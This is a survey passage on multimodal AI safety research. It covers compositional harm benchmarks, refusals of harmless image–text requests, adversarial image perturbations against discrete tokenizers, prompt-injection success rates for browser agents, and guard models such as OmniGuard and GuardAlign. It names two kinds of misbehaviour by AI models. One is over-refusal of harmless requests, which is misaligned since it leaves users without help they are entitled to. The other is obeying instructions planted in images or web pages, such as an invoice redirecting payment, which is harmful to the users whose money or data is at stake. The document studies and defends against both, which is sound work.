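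Yu and colleagues got a much weaker result from SPA-VL than Pan and colleagues did on the same model. Harmful answers to combined image, speech and text fell from 69.4% to 51.0% in Yu and colleagues' tests, compared with 61.3% to 20.1% in Pan and colleagues'. Both used requests from Omni-SafetyBench, but with different judges and mixes of forms, and Yu and colleagues were testing SPA-VL as a competitor to their own method. The effect of a remedy evidently depends a good deal on who applies it and how.

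Their own method trains only the shared safety neurons, about 0.05% of the language model's parameters. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it cut harmful answers to the three-modality requests from 40.0% to 3.6%. Training the same number of random neurons on the same data helped far less, so the choice of neurons matters. The model refused 41% of harmless requests both before and after training, which is a very high rate. The training requests came from the same benchmark as most of the tests, which gives the method an advantage. On two other benchmarks, one with images and one with speech, SPA-VL did slightly better on this model.

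Safe RLHF-V, from 2025, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximizes helpfulness while holding harm below a limit. A refusal stays below any limit on harm, so only the helpfulness score discourages needless refusals, and it must penalize them enough to do so.

Later work changes what the model learns from. *SafeGRPO* (2025) applies GRPO to Qwen3-VL and replaces the reward model with rules. The model labels the safety of each modality as it reasons, and the rules check the labels, the format and whether the model's behaviour matches the labels. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) trains on whole conversations and reports that the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL fell from 48.9% to 28.1% on a multi-turn benchmark. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on curated answers also teaches the model their style, mistakes and threshold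 for refusing. It proposes training data close to what the model would have written itself, which should disturb its other abilities less.

The models in these training experiments all generate text but not images. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect further problems in models that do generate images. They trained Janus-Pro and Harmon to generate 600 invented faces from invented names. Both models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but did little better than guessing when asked to describe the same people in words. This happened even though all the new learning was in the backbone that text and images share.

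Safety training on text alone can fail to stop a model from generating unsafe images. In one test, a model trained this way refused to generate an unsafe image when the request used the usual name for the content, but complied when it used an unrelated expression for the same thing.

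## Harm that appears only when inputs are combined

Compositional harm arises from a combination of inputs that are each harmless alone. For example, someone might photograph an open panel and type, "How do I disconnect the red wire?" A model should answer if the photograph shows a doorbell, but the same answer could kill the person if it shows high-voltage equipment. The question is harmless without the photograph, and the photograph is harmless without the question and could come from a textbook.

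Moving a harmful request into another modality is a different problem, because a single input still contains all the harm. If someone photographs a harmful note instead of typing it, a check of the photograph alone could find the harm.

Answers that are dangerous only in a particular setting form a broader category than compositional harm, because the category is defined by the output. "Disconnect the red wire" is dangerous at a high-voltage panel whether or not the user has sent a picture of the panel. If the input shows the panel, the harm is also compositional. Otherwise, no check of the input can find the danger, and the model can only ask what the wire belongs to. The contextual judgments in Uni-SafeBench are broader still, since they also cover answers to openly harmful requests.

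### Two questions and two photographs

A system might use one filter for text and another for images, and answer only if both approve. Consider two questions and two photographs:

| | Doorbell | High-voltage equipment |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I disconnect the red wire?" | Harmless | Harmful |
| "What is the red wire for?" | Harmless | Harmless |

The three harmless pairs get through only if the text filter approves both questions and the image filter approves both photographs, but then the harmful pair gets through too. To block it, the system must reject either the first question, which also blocks the harmless question about the doorbell, or the second photograph, which also blocks the harmless question about what the wire is for.

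Filters that give scores can get around this. If the first question and the second photograph each count for one point of risk, and the system blocks anything with two points, it blocks only the harmful pair. But adding scores fails when each question is dangerous with a different picture:

| | Standing at a kerb beside fast traffic | Standing on a level crossing as the barriers close |
|---|---|---|
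| "Can I stay where I am?" | Harmless | Harmful |
| "Can I keep walking?" | Harmful | Harmless |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the risk scores of the two questions and $c$ and $d$ those of the two pictures, and suppose the system blocks a pair when its two scores add up to at least $\theta$. Blocking both harmful pairs requires $a + d \ge \theta$ and $b + c \ge \theta$, so the four scores must add up to at least $2\theta$. Passing both harmless pairs requires $a + c < \theta$ and $b + d < \theta$, so the four scores must add up to less than $2\theta$. No set of separate scores can therefore block both harmful pairs and pass both harmless ones.

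He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, measure this kind of dependence by crossing two images with two requests. If $f_{ij}$ is 1 when image $i$ and request $j$ are risky together and 0 otherwise, the interaction is

$$\Delta = (f_{00} - f_{01}) - (f_{10} - f_{11}).$$

The interaction is 0 when changing the request has the same effect with either image. Its size is 1 in the wire example and 2 in the level-crossing example. The benchmark JudiBench includes 123 such groups, and about half of them have an interaction. In one group, a frayed sling is risky for lifting a load but not for an unloaded demonstration in a lesson.

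The argument rules out separate filters, but it isn't a reason to prefer early fusion over late fusion. In both designs a single transformer processes the picture and the text together, so either could learn to detect harmful combinations.

### How often models miss the combination

An early benchmark, SIUO, contains 167 hand-written cases in which a harmless image and a harmless text are unsafe together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) reports that the content filters of two commercial services rated about 95% of the inputs as safe, which is expected if the filters check the image and the text separately. Of 15 models tested, 13 gave safe answers less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, did so 53% of the time. The models were all from 2023 and 2024 and answered only in text.

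MSSBench tests situational safety, which is whether a request is safe in the situation an image shows. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) describes 1,960 combinations of a query and an image, half safe and half unsafe. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran three models with continuous image features on MSSBench's chat questions. They counted a pair as correct only if the model accepted the query with the safe image and rejected it with the unsafe one. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 18% of 600 pairs right, InternVL3-8B 12% and Gemma-3-12B 32%. Flipping a coin for each image would get 25%, so two of the models did worse than chance, which can happen when a model usually gives both images the same verdict.

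In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people rate the image alone, the text alone and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe for each of 8,187 image–text pairs. The models they compared labelled about 90% of the pairs correctly when both parts and the combination were unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when only the combination was unsafe. With borderline counted as safe, GPT-5 was 81.6% accurate on the whole benchmark, compared with 67% for a model that labelled everything safe.

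Video has received less attention. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) tests models that take video input, using videos constructed to match its queries. The image benchmarks above use still pictures, so they can't test for hazards that depend on the order of events, such as whether someone closes a valve before or after opening a pipe.

### When the question gives the harm away

A safety test can include images that a model doesn't need to answer correctly. If the question is "How do I disconnect this high-voltage cable?", a model can give the right warning without using the photograph. Critics object that many multimodal safety tests reveal the harm in the text this way, so training on text alone appears to solve a multimodal problem.

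The VLSBench benchmark is a response to this objection. As Palaskar and colleagues describe it, unsafe-looking wording was removed from the questions, so a model has to recognize the harm in the image. The objection still holds in part, because text-only safety training is enough when the text reveals the harm. When it doesn't, training with images looks more promising.

Removing the leak from the text isn't enough to make a test compositional. If the image alone carries the harm, an image filter could catch it without processing the question. To rule out both shortcuts, each text and each image must appear equally often in harmless and harmful pairs, as in the level-crossing table.

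Even careful benchmarks can include questions that a model can judge correctly from the text alone. SSU-Bench, from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, has 57 pairs of questions that share an image and differ in one word. With a picture of a cliff edge, for example, one question asks about standing "behind" the railing and the other about standing "beyond" it, which sounds dangerous even without the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged both questions correctly in 43 pairs with the image and in 23 pairs without it.

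### A picture, a sound and a sentence

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) adds sound by testing whether models can judge a situation from an image, an audio clip and an utterance together. Nearly all of its 1,196 scenarios come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in one or two conditions. The scenarios cover physical harm, social harm, illegal acts and property damage.

The team built the scenarios in several steps:

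1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed rules in which several conditions together make a situation unsafe, and then changed one or two conditions to make a safe counterpart.
2. It described a picture and a sound for each scenario and wrote an utterance.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the pictures and Stable Audio the sounds, in clips of six seconds per sound event.
4. People removed unrealistic scenarios, as well as pictures and sounds that did not match their descriptions.

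Each model analysed the image, then the sound and utterance, and then judged the situation. GPT-4o converted its answer into "safe" or "unsafe". A model that gives both scenarios of a pair the same verdict gets one of them right, so 50% means that it can't tell them apart. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each category:

| Model | Safe scenarios judged safe | Unsafe scenarios judged unsafe | Accuracy on physical harm and property damage | Accuracy on social harm and illegal acts |
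|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 73% | 56% | 79% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 71% | 76% | 53% |
| InternOmni | 61% | 65% | 71% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 58% | 66% | 72% | 52% |
| AnyGPT | 78% | 42% | 68% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68% | 43% | 59% | 52% |
| OmniVinci | 33% | 78% | 55% | 55% |

AnyGPT is the only model tested that is known to use discrete tokens for every modality. It ranks in the middle of the group and misses more than half of the unsafe scenarios, but we can't tell from one older model whether discrete tokens help or hurt.

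Most models did reasonably well on physical harm and property damage, where the danger is often visible or audible, as with smoke or breaking glass. All models scored close to chance on social harm and illegal acts, which Luong and colleagues attribute to difficulty combining subtle cues.

Another explanation is that the benchmark's inputs may leave out some of the conditions that decide the answer. The model receives the utterance as text, without tone of voice, and the instructions for writing it asked for ambiguous wording. The instructions for the audio excluded voices, including whispering and shouting. Yet the deciding conditions include a "dismissive tone" and "whispered threats". No model could detect such a condition if the text, audio and still image all fail to convey it. Human results on the same inputs would help test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report any.

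### Refusing harmless combinations

The opposite error is to refuse a harmless combination because one part looks alarming. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill the dragon in a video game screenshot. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* describes MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models may refuse because of the accompanying images.

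Many safety benchmarks, like Uni-SafeBench, contain only unsafe items, so they can't detect when a model wrongly flags safe ones. The test suite in *MSTS* (2025) has the same limitation. Its 400 prompts are fully unsafe only when text and image are combined. In tests by Palaskar and colleagues, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking flagged 99.5% of these prompts, the highest share of any model tested. On VLSU, which also contains safe and borderline pairs, it had the lowest accuracy, 40.8%, where flagging every pair as unsafe would score 33%. *MSTS* also describes the reverse case, in which models are "safe by accident" because they fail to understand the prompt.

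Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, measure both errors in 16 models. One set of image–text pairs is harmful only in combination. In another, the text or image looks alarming but the request is harmless:

| Model | Harmful combinations handled safely | Harmless combinations answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 58.9% | 86.9% |
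| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.6% | 74.5% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest safety score of all 16 models and the lowest score on harmless requests. Gemini 3 Pro scores near the top on safety and leads on harmless requests, so a model can do fairly well at both, although Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between them.

The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B tells the two kinds of request apart better than the ordinary version, even though its safety score is lower, at 58.9%. If thinking had only made the model more willing to answer, the score would have fallen to about 40%, by the rough bell-curve calculation used earlier.

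Instructions can change how readily a model refuses requests without making it better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Palaskar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 an instruction that stressed avoiding harm, and then one that stressed being helpful. Refusals of safe requests fell from 34.7% to 4.6% and refusals of borderline ones from 62.4% to 10.4%, but refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. If only the model's threshold for refusing had changed, it would be expected to refuse about 51% of unsafe requests. With the helpful instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused more safe requests (22.7%, up from 12.9%) and fewer unsafe ones (57.5%, down from 71.2%), so both kinds of error increased.

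### Perception, inference or policy?

A model that explains how to disconnect the high-voltage wire may have failed at perception, inference or policy. It may not have perceived what the equipment was. It may have recognized the equipment but not inferred that touching the wire is dangerous. Or it may have recognized the danger and given the instructions anyway.

A researcher can test perception by asking whether the photograph shows high-voltage equipment, and test inference by stating that fact in words and asking whether disconnecting the wire would be dangerous. If the model passes both tests with the original photograph and still gives the instructions without a warning, policy is the more likely explanation, although the model may also have failed to make the connection unprompted.

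Some results suggest that the problem is perception. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), models do better on MSSBench when they receive accurate captions, and Luong and colleagues found the same when they replaced MCBench's pictures with descriptions. But a caption does more than make up for poor vision, because whoever writes the caption has already done part of the inference by picking out the detail that matters.

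SSU-Bench tests perception more directly. It has 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one image and red in the other. The model judges whether a request like "Can I cross now?" is safe with each image, and separately answers a question about the changed detail, such as whether the light is red.

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
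|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both safety verdicts correct | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Pairs with the detail correct in both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, detail correct in the unsafe image | 19 | 30 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model missed the danger, it answered the question about the detail correctly. In 54 of these, it was also right about the safe image, which makes a tendency to say yes a less likely explanation. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, showed the same pattern. Because the question directs the model to the hazard, a correct answer shows that the information was available, but not that the model would have picked it out unprompted.

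Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also traced where the information gets lost. They copied internal states from the run with the safe image into the run with the unsafe one, at one layer and chosen positions, and measured how much the verdict changed. In correctly judged pairs, the verdict depended on the changed region in early layers, on the text after the image in middle layers, and on the last input token in later layers. When a model missed a hazard it could identify, the text after the image shifted only 9% to 20% as much as in correctly judged pairs. When the question was about the detail instead of safety, it shifted 75% to 85% as much.

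Information about the hazard therefore reached the model but mostly did not reach the text positions where the model processes the request. Strengthening the attention from this text to the most relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 such hazards, while the best alternative recovered 18. This is good evidence for a failure of inference in these models, all of which use continuous image features.

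Perception can still be the limiting factor when a hazard is hard to spot. *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) introduces 1,200 image–text pairs with deliberately inconspicuous hazards and gives the model a tool for zooming in. A fully discrete model might have more trouble with such hazards because its tokenizer may have discarded them.

Palaskar and colleagues find that in 34% of the errors on image-text combinations, the model had rated both the image and the text correctly. Weak image encoders could still explain some of these errors, contrary to what they conclude, because a model can correctly rate a photograph as safe without noticing the detail that makes the combination dangerous.

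In the inference test on MCBench, Luong and colleagues replaced the picture, sound and utterance with a list of the conditions that decide each case. Three models then recognized at least 98% of the unsafe scenarios, but also judged most of the safe ones unsafe. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's average accuracy even fell slightly, from 64.5% to about 62%.

One scenario that the benchmark labels safe combines "driving", "text notification" and "voice command". Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as unsafe because a message can distract a driver even if the driver answers by voice. The benchmark counts this answer as an error, but it is defensible. The disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which is a policy question.

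Labelling inputs only as "safe" or "unsafe" also leaves out what a good response would be. In an example from He et al., a user asks where the lift is and sends a picture of a burning corridor. Refusing would leave the person without help, but giving directions to the lift could be fatal. JudiBench therefore distinguishes four responses: allow, warn, review (ask or check first) and refuse. Even with written rules, two annotators chose the same response in only 85.5% of cases.

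JudiBench also tests policy separately by changing a rule while keeping the image and request the same. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 17.7% on these tests. A smaller model that He and colleagues trained for the task scored 70.2%. This suggests that models can learn to apply a changed rule, although the smaller model's training data came from the same project as the test.

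## Untrusted images and audio, and the filters around the model

In the examples so far, the harm came from what a user asked or showed. But many images and recordings come from other people, such as the owner of a website, the sender of an email or a presenter on a television in the background. These people may be able to influence a model that processes their content.

Images and audio are harder to screen than text. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million brightness values from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to four levels, the number of possible variants has about three million digits, and few people could tell the variants apart at a glance. Audio is also slow to check, because an hour of it takes an hour to play. Images and audio can also contain words that the model mistakes for instructions from its user.

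### Disturbed signals and embedded instructions

An attacker can change an image or a recording so slightly that people don't notice, but the model's encoder produces quite different features. An attacker can also put instructions in the input, which the model reads correctly but should not follow. For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay an invoice, and the scanned invoice might contain a line telling AI systems to send the money elsewhere. Both kinds of attack have changed the behaviour of models in tests.

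Better perception may help a model resist disturbances, but it also lets the model read more embedded instructions. The model can't ignore every instruction in an image, because people photograph recipes and assembly guides and ask for help following them. In an interleaved sequence, markers can show which tokens belong to an image, so the model could learn to give words in the image less authority. This is harder with audio, because one recording can contain both the user's voice and a television's with no marker between them.

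### Does rounding to tokens protect a model?

Rounding to a codebook does remove some small changes. Let $d_1$ be the distance from the encoder's vector $z$ to the nearest codebook entry, and $d_2$ the distance to the second nearest. The code is certain to stay the same if $z$ moves by less than

$$\frac{d_2 - d_1}{2} .$$

If the entries are 0, 10 and 20, the number 13 rounds to 10, and still does after any change smaller than 2. But 14.9 is just below the boundary at 15, so adding 0.2 makes it round to 20 instead of 10.

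This guarantee covers changes in $z$, not changes in the pixels. The encoder comes before the rounding, and it can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in $z$. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, measured the effect on three systems that take in images as discrete codes. UniTok is a tokenizer that can also classify images, UniTok-MLLM combines it with the language model LLaMA-2-7B, and FuseLIP is an early-fusion model that turns images and text into vectors for search and classification. The disturbances moved each brightness value by at most four levels:

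| System and task | Accuracy on clean images | On disturbed images | Clean, after retraining | Disturbed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, classification | 84.1% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 50.1% |
| FuseLIP, classification and search | 77.3% | 0.6% | 72.2% | 38.3% |
| UniTok-MLLM, questions about images | 66.9% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 39.4% |

Rounding alone gave these systems almost no protection. The study didn't include matching systems with continuous features, so it doesn't show whether rounding made them slightly safer.

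The codes were also unstable. Even when a disturbance failed to change FuseLIP's answer, it changed 125 or 126 of the image's 128 codes on average, depending on the version. Many of the new codes presumably meant something close to the old ones, so the number of changed codes is a poor measure of the damage.

The last two columns show the team's defence, which retrains only the encoder. For a clean image $x$ and a disturbed copy $x + \delta$, training reduces

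$$\sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x+\delta) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(x) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the retrained encoder's vector at position $i$ and $h_i^{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder's. The retrained encoder thus learns to represent the disturbed copy as the old one represented the clean image. The codebook and the language model stay the same, so developers can swap the new encoder into a finished system, and the training images need no labels.

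The defence lowers UniTok-MLLM's accuracy on ordinary images by almost 8 points, which is a big sacrifice if hostile images are rare. Training the whole system on one task worked better on that task but generalized badly. With the tokenizer from that training, FuseLIP's accuracy on one set of clean search tasks fell from 71.8% to 15.2%, whereas with the encoder-only method it fell to 60.4%.

In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about rounding. They added it to models of the LLaVA type, which normally use continuous image features. One codebook of 16,000 entries covers patches of the image, and another of 128 covers the whole image. They measured how often each model avoided giving a harmful answer in six tests, four with disturbed images and two with harmful content placed openly in the image. Q-MLLM-7B averaged 98.4%, compared with 49.5% for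 LLaVA-1.5. Q-MLLM-8B averaged 96.9%, compared with 60.7% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which is built on the same Llama 3 language model.

The two studies measure different things, so a model that misreads a disturbed image and then declines a harmful request fails by Bhagwatkar and colleagues' measure but succeeds by Zhao and colleagues'. Q-MLLM also has a built-in filter that rejects an image if its whole-image code mostly matches a harmful category in a labelled sample.

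The tests also differ in how they treat the rounding step. Zhao and colleagues say that rounding blocks the signal attackers use to search for an effective disturbance, and they ran attacks developed for models with continuous features in their original set-ups. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used tests that take rounding into account. These tests are more informative, because a defence can do well by obstructing one kind of search while the weakness remains. Rounding is therefore no substitute for a robust encoder, and a claim that discrete tokens make a model safer needs tests designed for discrete tokens.

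### Instructions on web pages and screens

Developers call embedded instructions "prompt injection" and measure it mostly in agents, which browse the web or operate a computer for a user. In an article from late 2025, Anthropic wrote that any web page, advertisement or embedded document can carry such instructions, and that a browser agent can do a lot of damage because it can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The company called the problem far from solved. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

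The figures below come from Anthropic, which VentureBeat singled out in early 2026 for publishing such numbers. Anthropic has not disclosed how images enter its models.

| Claude model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browser, model alone | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, with added safeguards | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Screen-based tasks, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
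| Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | By the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would be enough to reach about 79%, and 200 would almost always succeed. Some scenarios must therefore have been easy to exploit and others very hard. The single-attempt rate is a poor measure of how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

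Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. Screens seem riskier than code, but the two settings also differ in what the agent is asked to do and what it can do. A browser agent may receive a page as text, a screenshot or both. None of these rates separates instructions the model read in images from those it read as text, so they can't show how much risk the images add.

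The improvement with Opus 5 looks real. In the July 2026 system card, the report on tests that accompanies a release, Anthropic says the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The previous record was 2.6%, set by Mythos 5, whose card Anthropic had published the month before. Still, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and their card also has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

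### OmniGuard: one guard for four modalities

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs for unsafe content. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained two guard models that take in text, images, video and audio. They started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, which use continuous image and audio features.

The training data has more than 210,000 examples, mostly text. Only 2,240 of them combine text with an image, and none combine text with video or sound, so the guard had little opportunity to learn about harm that arises from combinations. Each example is labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories of any violation. Larger models then received the content with the correct label and wrote an explanation. The guard learned to produce the label, the categories and the explanation.

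The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe items that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before training | Trained on labels only | OmniGuard-7B | Best general-purpose model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 77.1 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Images | 56.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 75.2 (Qwen3-VL-235B) |
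| Video | 66.5 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 72.7 (Qwen3-VL-235B) |
| Audio | 54.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 | 60.2 (GPT-4o) |

Each score is an average over two to five benchmarks. A small guard can evidently match or beat much larger general models at this task. Most of the gain comes from the labels, and the explanations add only 1 to 2 points. The explanations matter more for combined inputs. There, training on labels alone made the guard worse than the original model on two of three benchmarks, while training with explanations made it better on all three.

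The team describes the guard as reasoning deliberately, but its output format puts the verdict first and the explanation last. If the model writes in that order, the explanation can't influence the verdict. The benefit of the explanation must then come from training, and a system that needs a fast response could act on the verdict before the explanation is finished.

The image scores need some caution because the paper lists the same number of training and test examples for each of the three image datasets (8,109, 1,999 and 4,571). This may be an error in the table, or the guard may have been tested on images from its training data. The paper also gives two different image scores for the 7B model, 75.2 in the text and 74.9 in the results table.

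The audio average combines very different results. OmniGuard-7B got an F1 score of 87.8 on written requests that a program had read aloud, but 43.7 on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech. Its accuracy on MuTox was 75.4%, but it made about 2.6 mistakes for every toxic clip it caught. Synthetic readings of text mainly test whether a guard understands the words, so they can't show whether it would notice a threatening tone.

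Leaving one modality out of the training lowered scores on that modality by only about 2 points on average. This is encouraging, but the spoken requests contain the same kind of material as the written ones, so some of the transfer from text to audio was easy.

### GuardAlign: hiding part of the picture

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDALIGN*, leave the model's weights alone and intervene while it runs. Their method first divides the image into patches and uses CLIP to compare them with written descriptions of unsafe content. Optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two collections are, finds the cheapest matching between patches and descriptions:

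$$d = \min_{T} \sum_{m,n} T_{mn}\,\big(1 - \cos(x_m, z_n)\big),$$

where $x_m$ is the vector of patch $m$, $z_n$ is the vector of description $n$, and $T_{mn}$ is how much of the patch's weight goes to that description. The weights of the patches and descriptions are fixed in advance. Patches that match unsafe descriptions at low cost are blacked out before the model receives the image.

The second step deals with harmful text by putting a short reminder of the assistant's role before the user's request and strengthening the model's attention to the reminder in the middle layers. Without the added attention, the reminder's influence fades, and a model may begin with a refusal, write "however" and then comply.

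The team tested GuardAlign on seven models with continuous image features. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut unsafe answers on the SPA-VL benchmark from 46.0% to 10.3%, compared with 17.0% for ETA, an earlier defence. The 39% reduction in the paper's abstract matches the drop from ETA's result, while the reduction from the unprotected model is 78%. The attention step alone cut unsafe answers only to 32.1%, which suggests that hiding patches accounts for much of the reduction.

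Running the benchmark took 42 minutes with GuardAlign, 37 minutes without any defence and two and a half hours with ETA. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about images, rose from 78.5% to 79.2%.

VQAv2 is unlikely to reveal the main drawback, however. If someone photographs a bleeding wound and asks how to dress it, the model needs the patch that looks alarming. A test of harmless questions about alarming images would show how often this happens. Because the method looks for harm in each patch, it also can't detect a hazard that depends on the question. The team has not tested the method on reasoning models, and notes that audio and video would need their own detectors.

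### Filters or training?

When a new kind of harm appears, developers can update a filter more easily than the main model, because retraining the model is expensive and may weaken its other abilities, as OmniGuard argues. But safety training that includes images or sound adds no separate step when the model runs, and it lets the model respond with a warning or a question where a simple filter can only block.

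Filters and the model's own defenses can work together. In Anthropic's browser test, added safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 by about four fifths. On Opus 4.6, they cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter. The tests differ, but an attacker who keeps trying has more chances to find an input that gets past both the filters and the model. A guard built on the same encoder as the model it protects is especially worrying, because a single change to the input might mislead both.

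False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than benchmarks suggest, because most real requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones will block 90 harmful requests and almost 5,000 harmless ones out of every 100,000. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. The F1 scores above come from collections with a much larger share of unsafe items, where the same filter would score much higher. Some developers accept false alarms where the stakes are high. Anthropic acknowledges in a September 2026 system card that its cybersecurity filters block some harmless requests.

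Live speech makes delay and false alarms harder to balance. A guard for text can wait for the whole message, but a voice assistant has to start replying soon after the user stops talking. If the guard checks two-second pieces and needs a second for each, the assistant must either wait or start answering before the check is done. Shorter pieces reduce the delay but remove context, so "how do I kill" may trigger an alarm before the speaker gets to "the weeds in my lawn". OmniGuard's audio benchmarks use finished clips, so its scores don't measure how well it would do on an unfinished sentence.

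## Risks from models that draw and speak

A model that generates images or speech can produce a convincing likeness of a real person. Text can also spread false claims about people, but readers know that anyone can type a sentence, while many still treat a photograph or recording as evidence that something happened.

Editing adds to the problem because a small change can reverse the meaning of a harmless picture. Suppose a photograph shows a mayor shaking hands with a builder, and a model puts an envelope of cash in the builder's other hand. Most of the picture is still genuine, including both faces. The harm also depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether the mayor agreed to the edit for a training course on bribery or a rival wants to post it as news.

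These abilities are fairly recent in general-purpose models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), GPT-4o has a built-in ability to produce photorealistic images and transform pictures that users upload. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, growing realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings that pass for real).

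Images can also carry dangerous text, which a filter that checks only the model's written reply would miss. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) describes prompts asking for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the resulting images accurate enough to potentially help.

### One unsafe target, seven tasks

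*UniSAFE*, from March 2026, tests whether a model's safety changes when a user asks for the same thing in different ways. The team started with short phrases that name what makes an output unsafe, such as "forged university diploma". Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each phrase into targets, which were either descriptions of specific unsafe pictures or innocent-sounding instructions that lead to unsafe text. It then wrote four ways to get each picture and three ways to get each text. Two experts checked the results, and a third settled disagreements.

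If the target were the mayor with the cash, the four image tasks would look like this:

- **Text to image:** the user describes the whole scene in words.
- **Image editing:** the user sends the photograph of the handshake and asks for an envelope in the builder's hand.
- **Image composition:** the user sends one photograph of the two men and another of the envelope, and asks the model to combine them.
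- **Multi-turn editing:** the model generates a harmless scene and changes it in three further steps, the last of which completes the target.

In the text tasks, the user types the instruction, sends it as words in an image, or divides it between a picture and a question. With 781 image targets and 1,226 text targets, there are 6,802 cases. (The appendix lists 862 image targets, which would make 7,126.) Three AI judges label each output as safe or unsafe. The rates below average their verdicts, with equal weight for each broad category of harm:

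| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Bagel | Show-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 26.4% | 44.0% | 66.8% | 60.6% |
| Image editing | 29.0% | 51.6% | 55.0% | – |
| Image composition | 34.8% | 43.5% | – | – |
| Multi-turn editing | 31.3% | 53.9% | 60.2% | – |
| Text answer to typed text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Text answer to words in an image | 5.5% | 26.5% | 46.1% | 0.0% |
| Text answer to an image and text | 12.7% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 5.3% |

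All four systems date from 2025 or earlier. The Gemini column combines Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures with Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. Of the open systems in the study, Janus-Pro and Show-o generate discrete image codes, while most of the others use diffusion or a related method.

### Are images really less safe than text?

The comparisons among the four image tasks are the best controlled, because the target picture stays the same and only the method of producing it changes. GPT-5 was 8.4 points less safe on composition than on text to image, a gap too large to attribute to chance with about 800 cases per task. Its extra 2.6 points for editing could be chance. Gemini was less safe on editing and multi-turn editing, but not on composition. The team's claim that the newer tasks are markedly riskier for commercial models is therefore only partly right.

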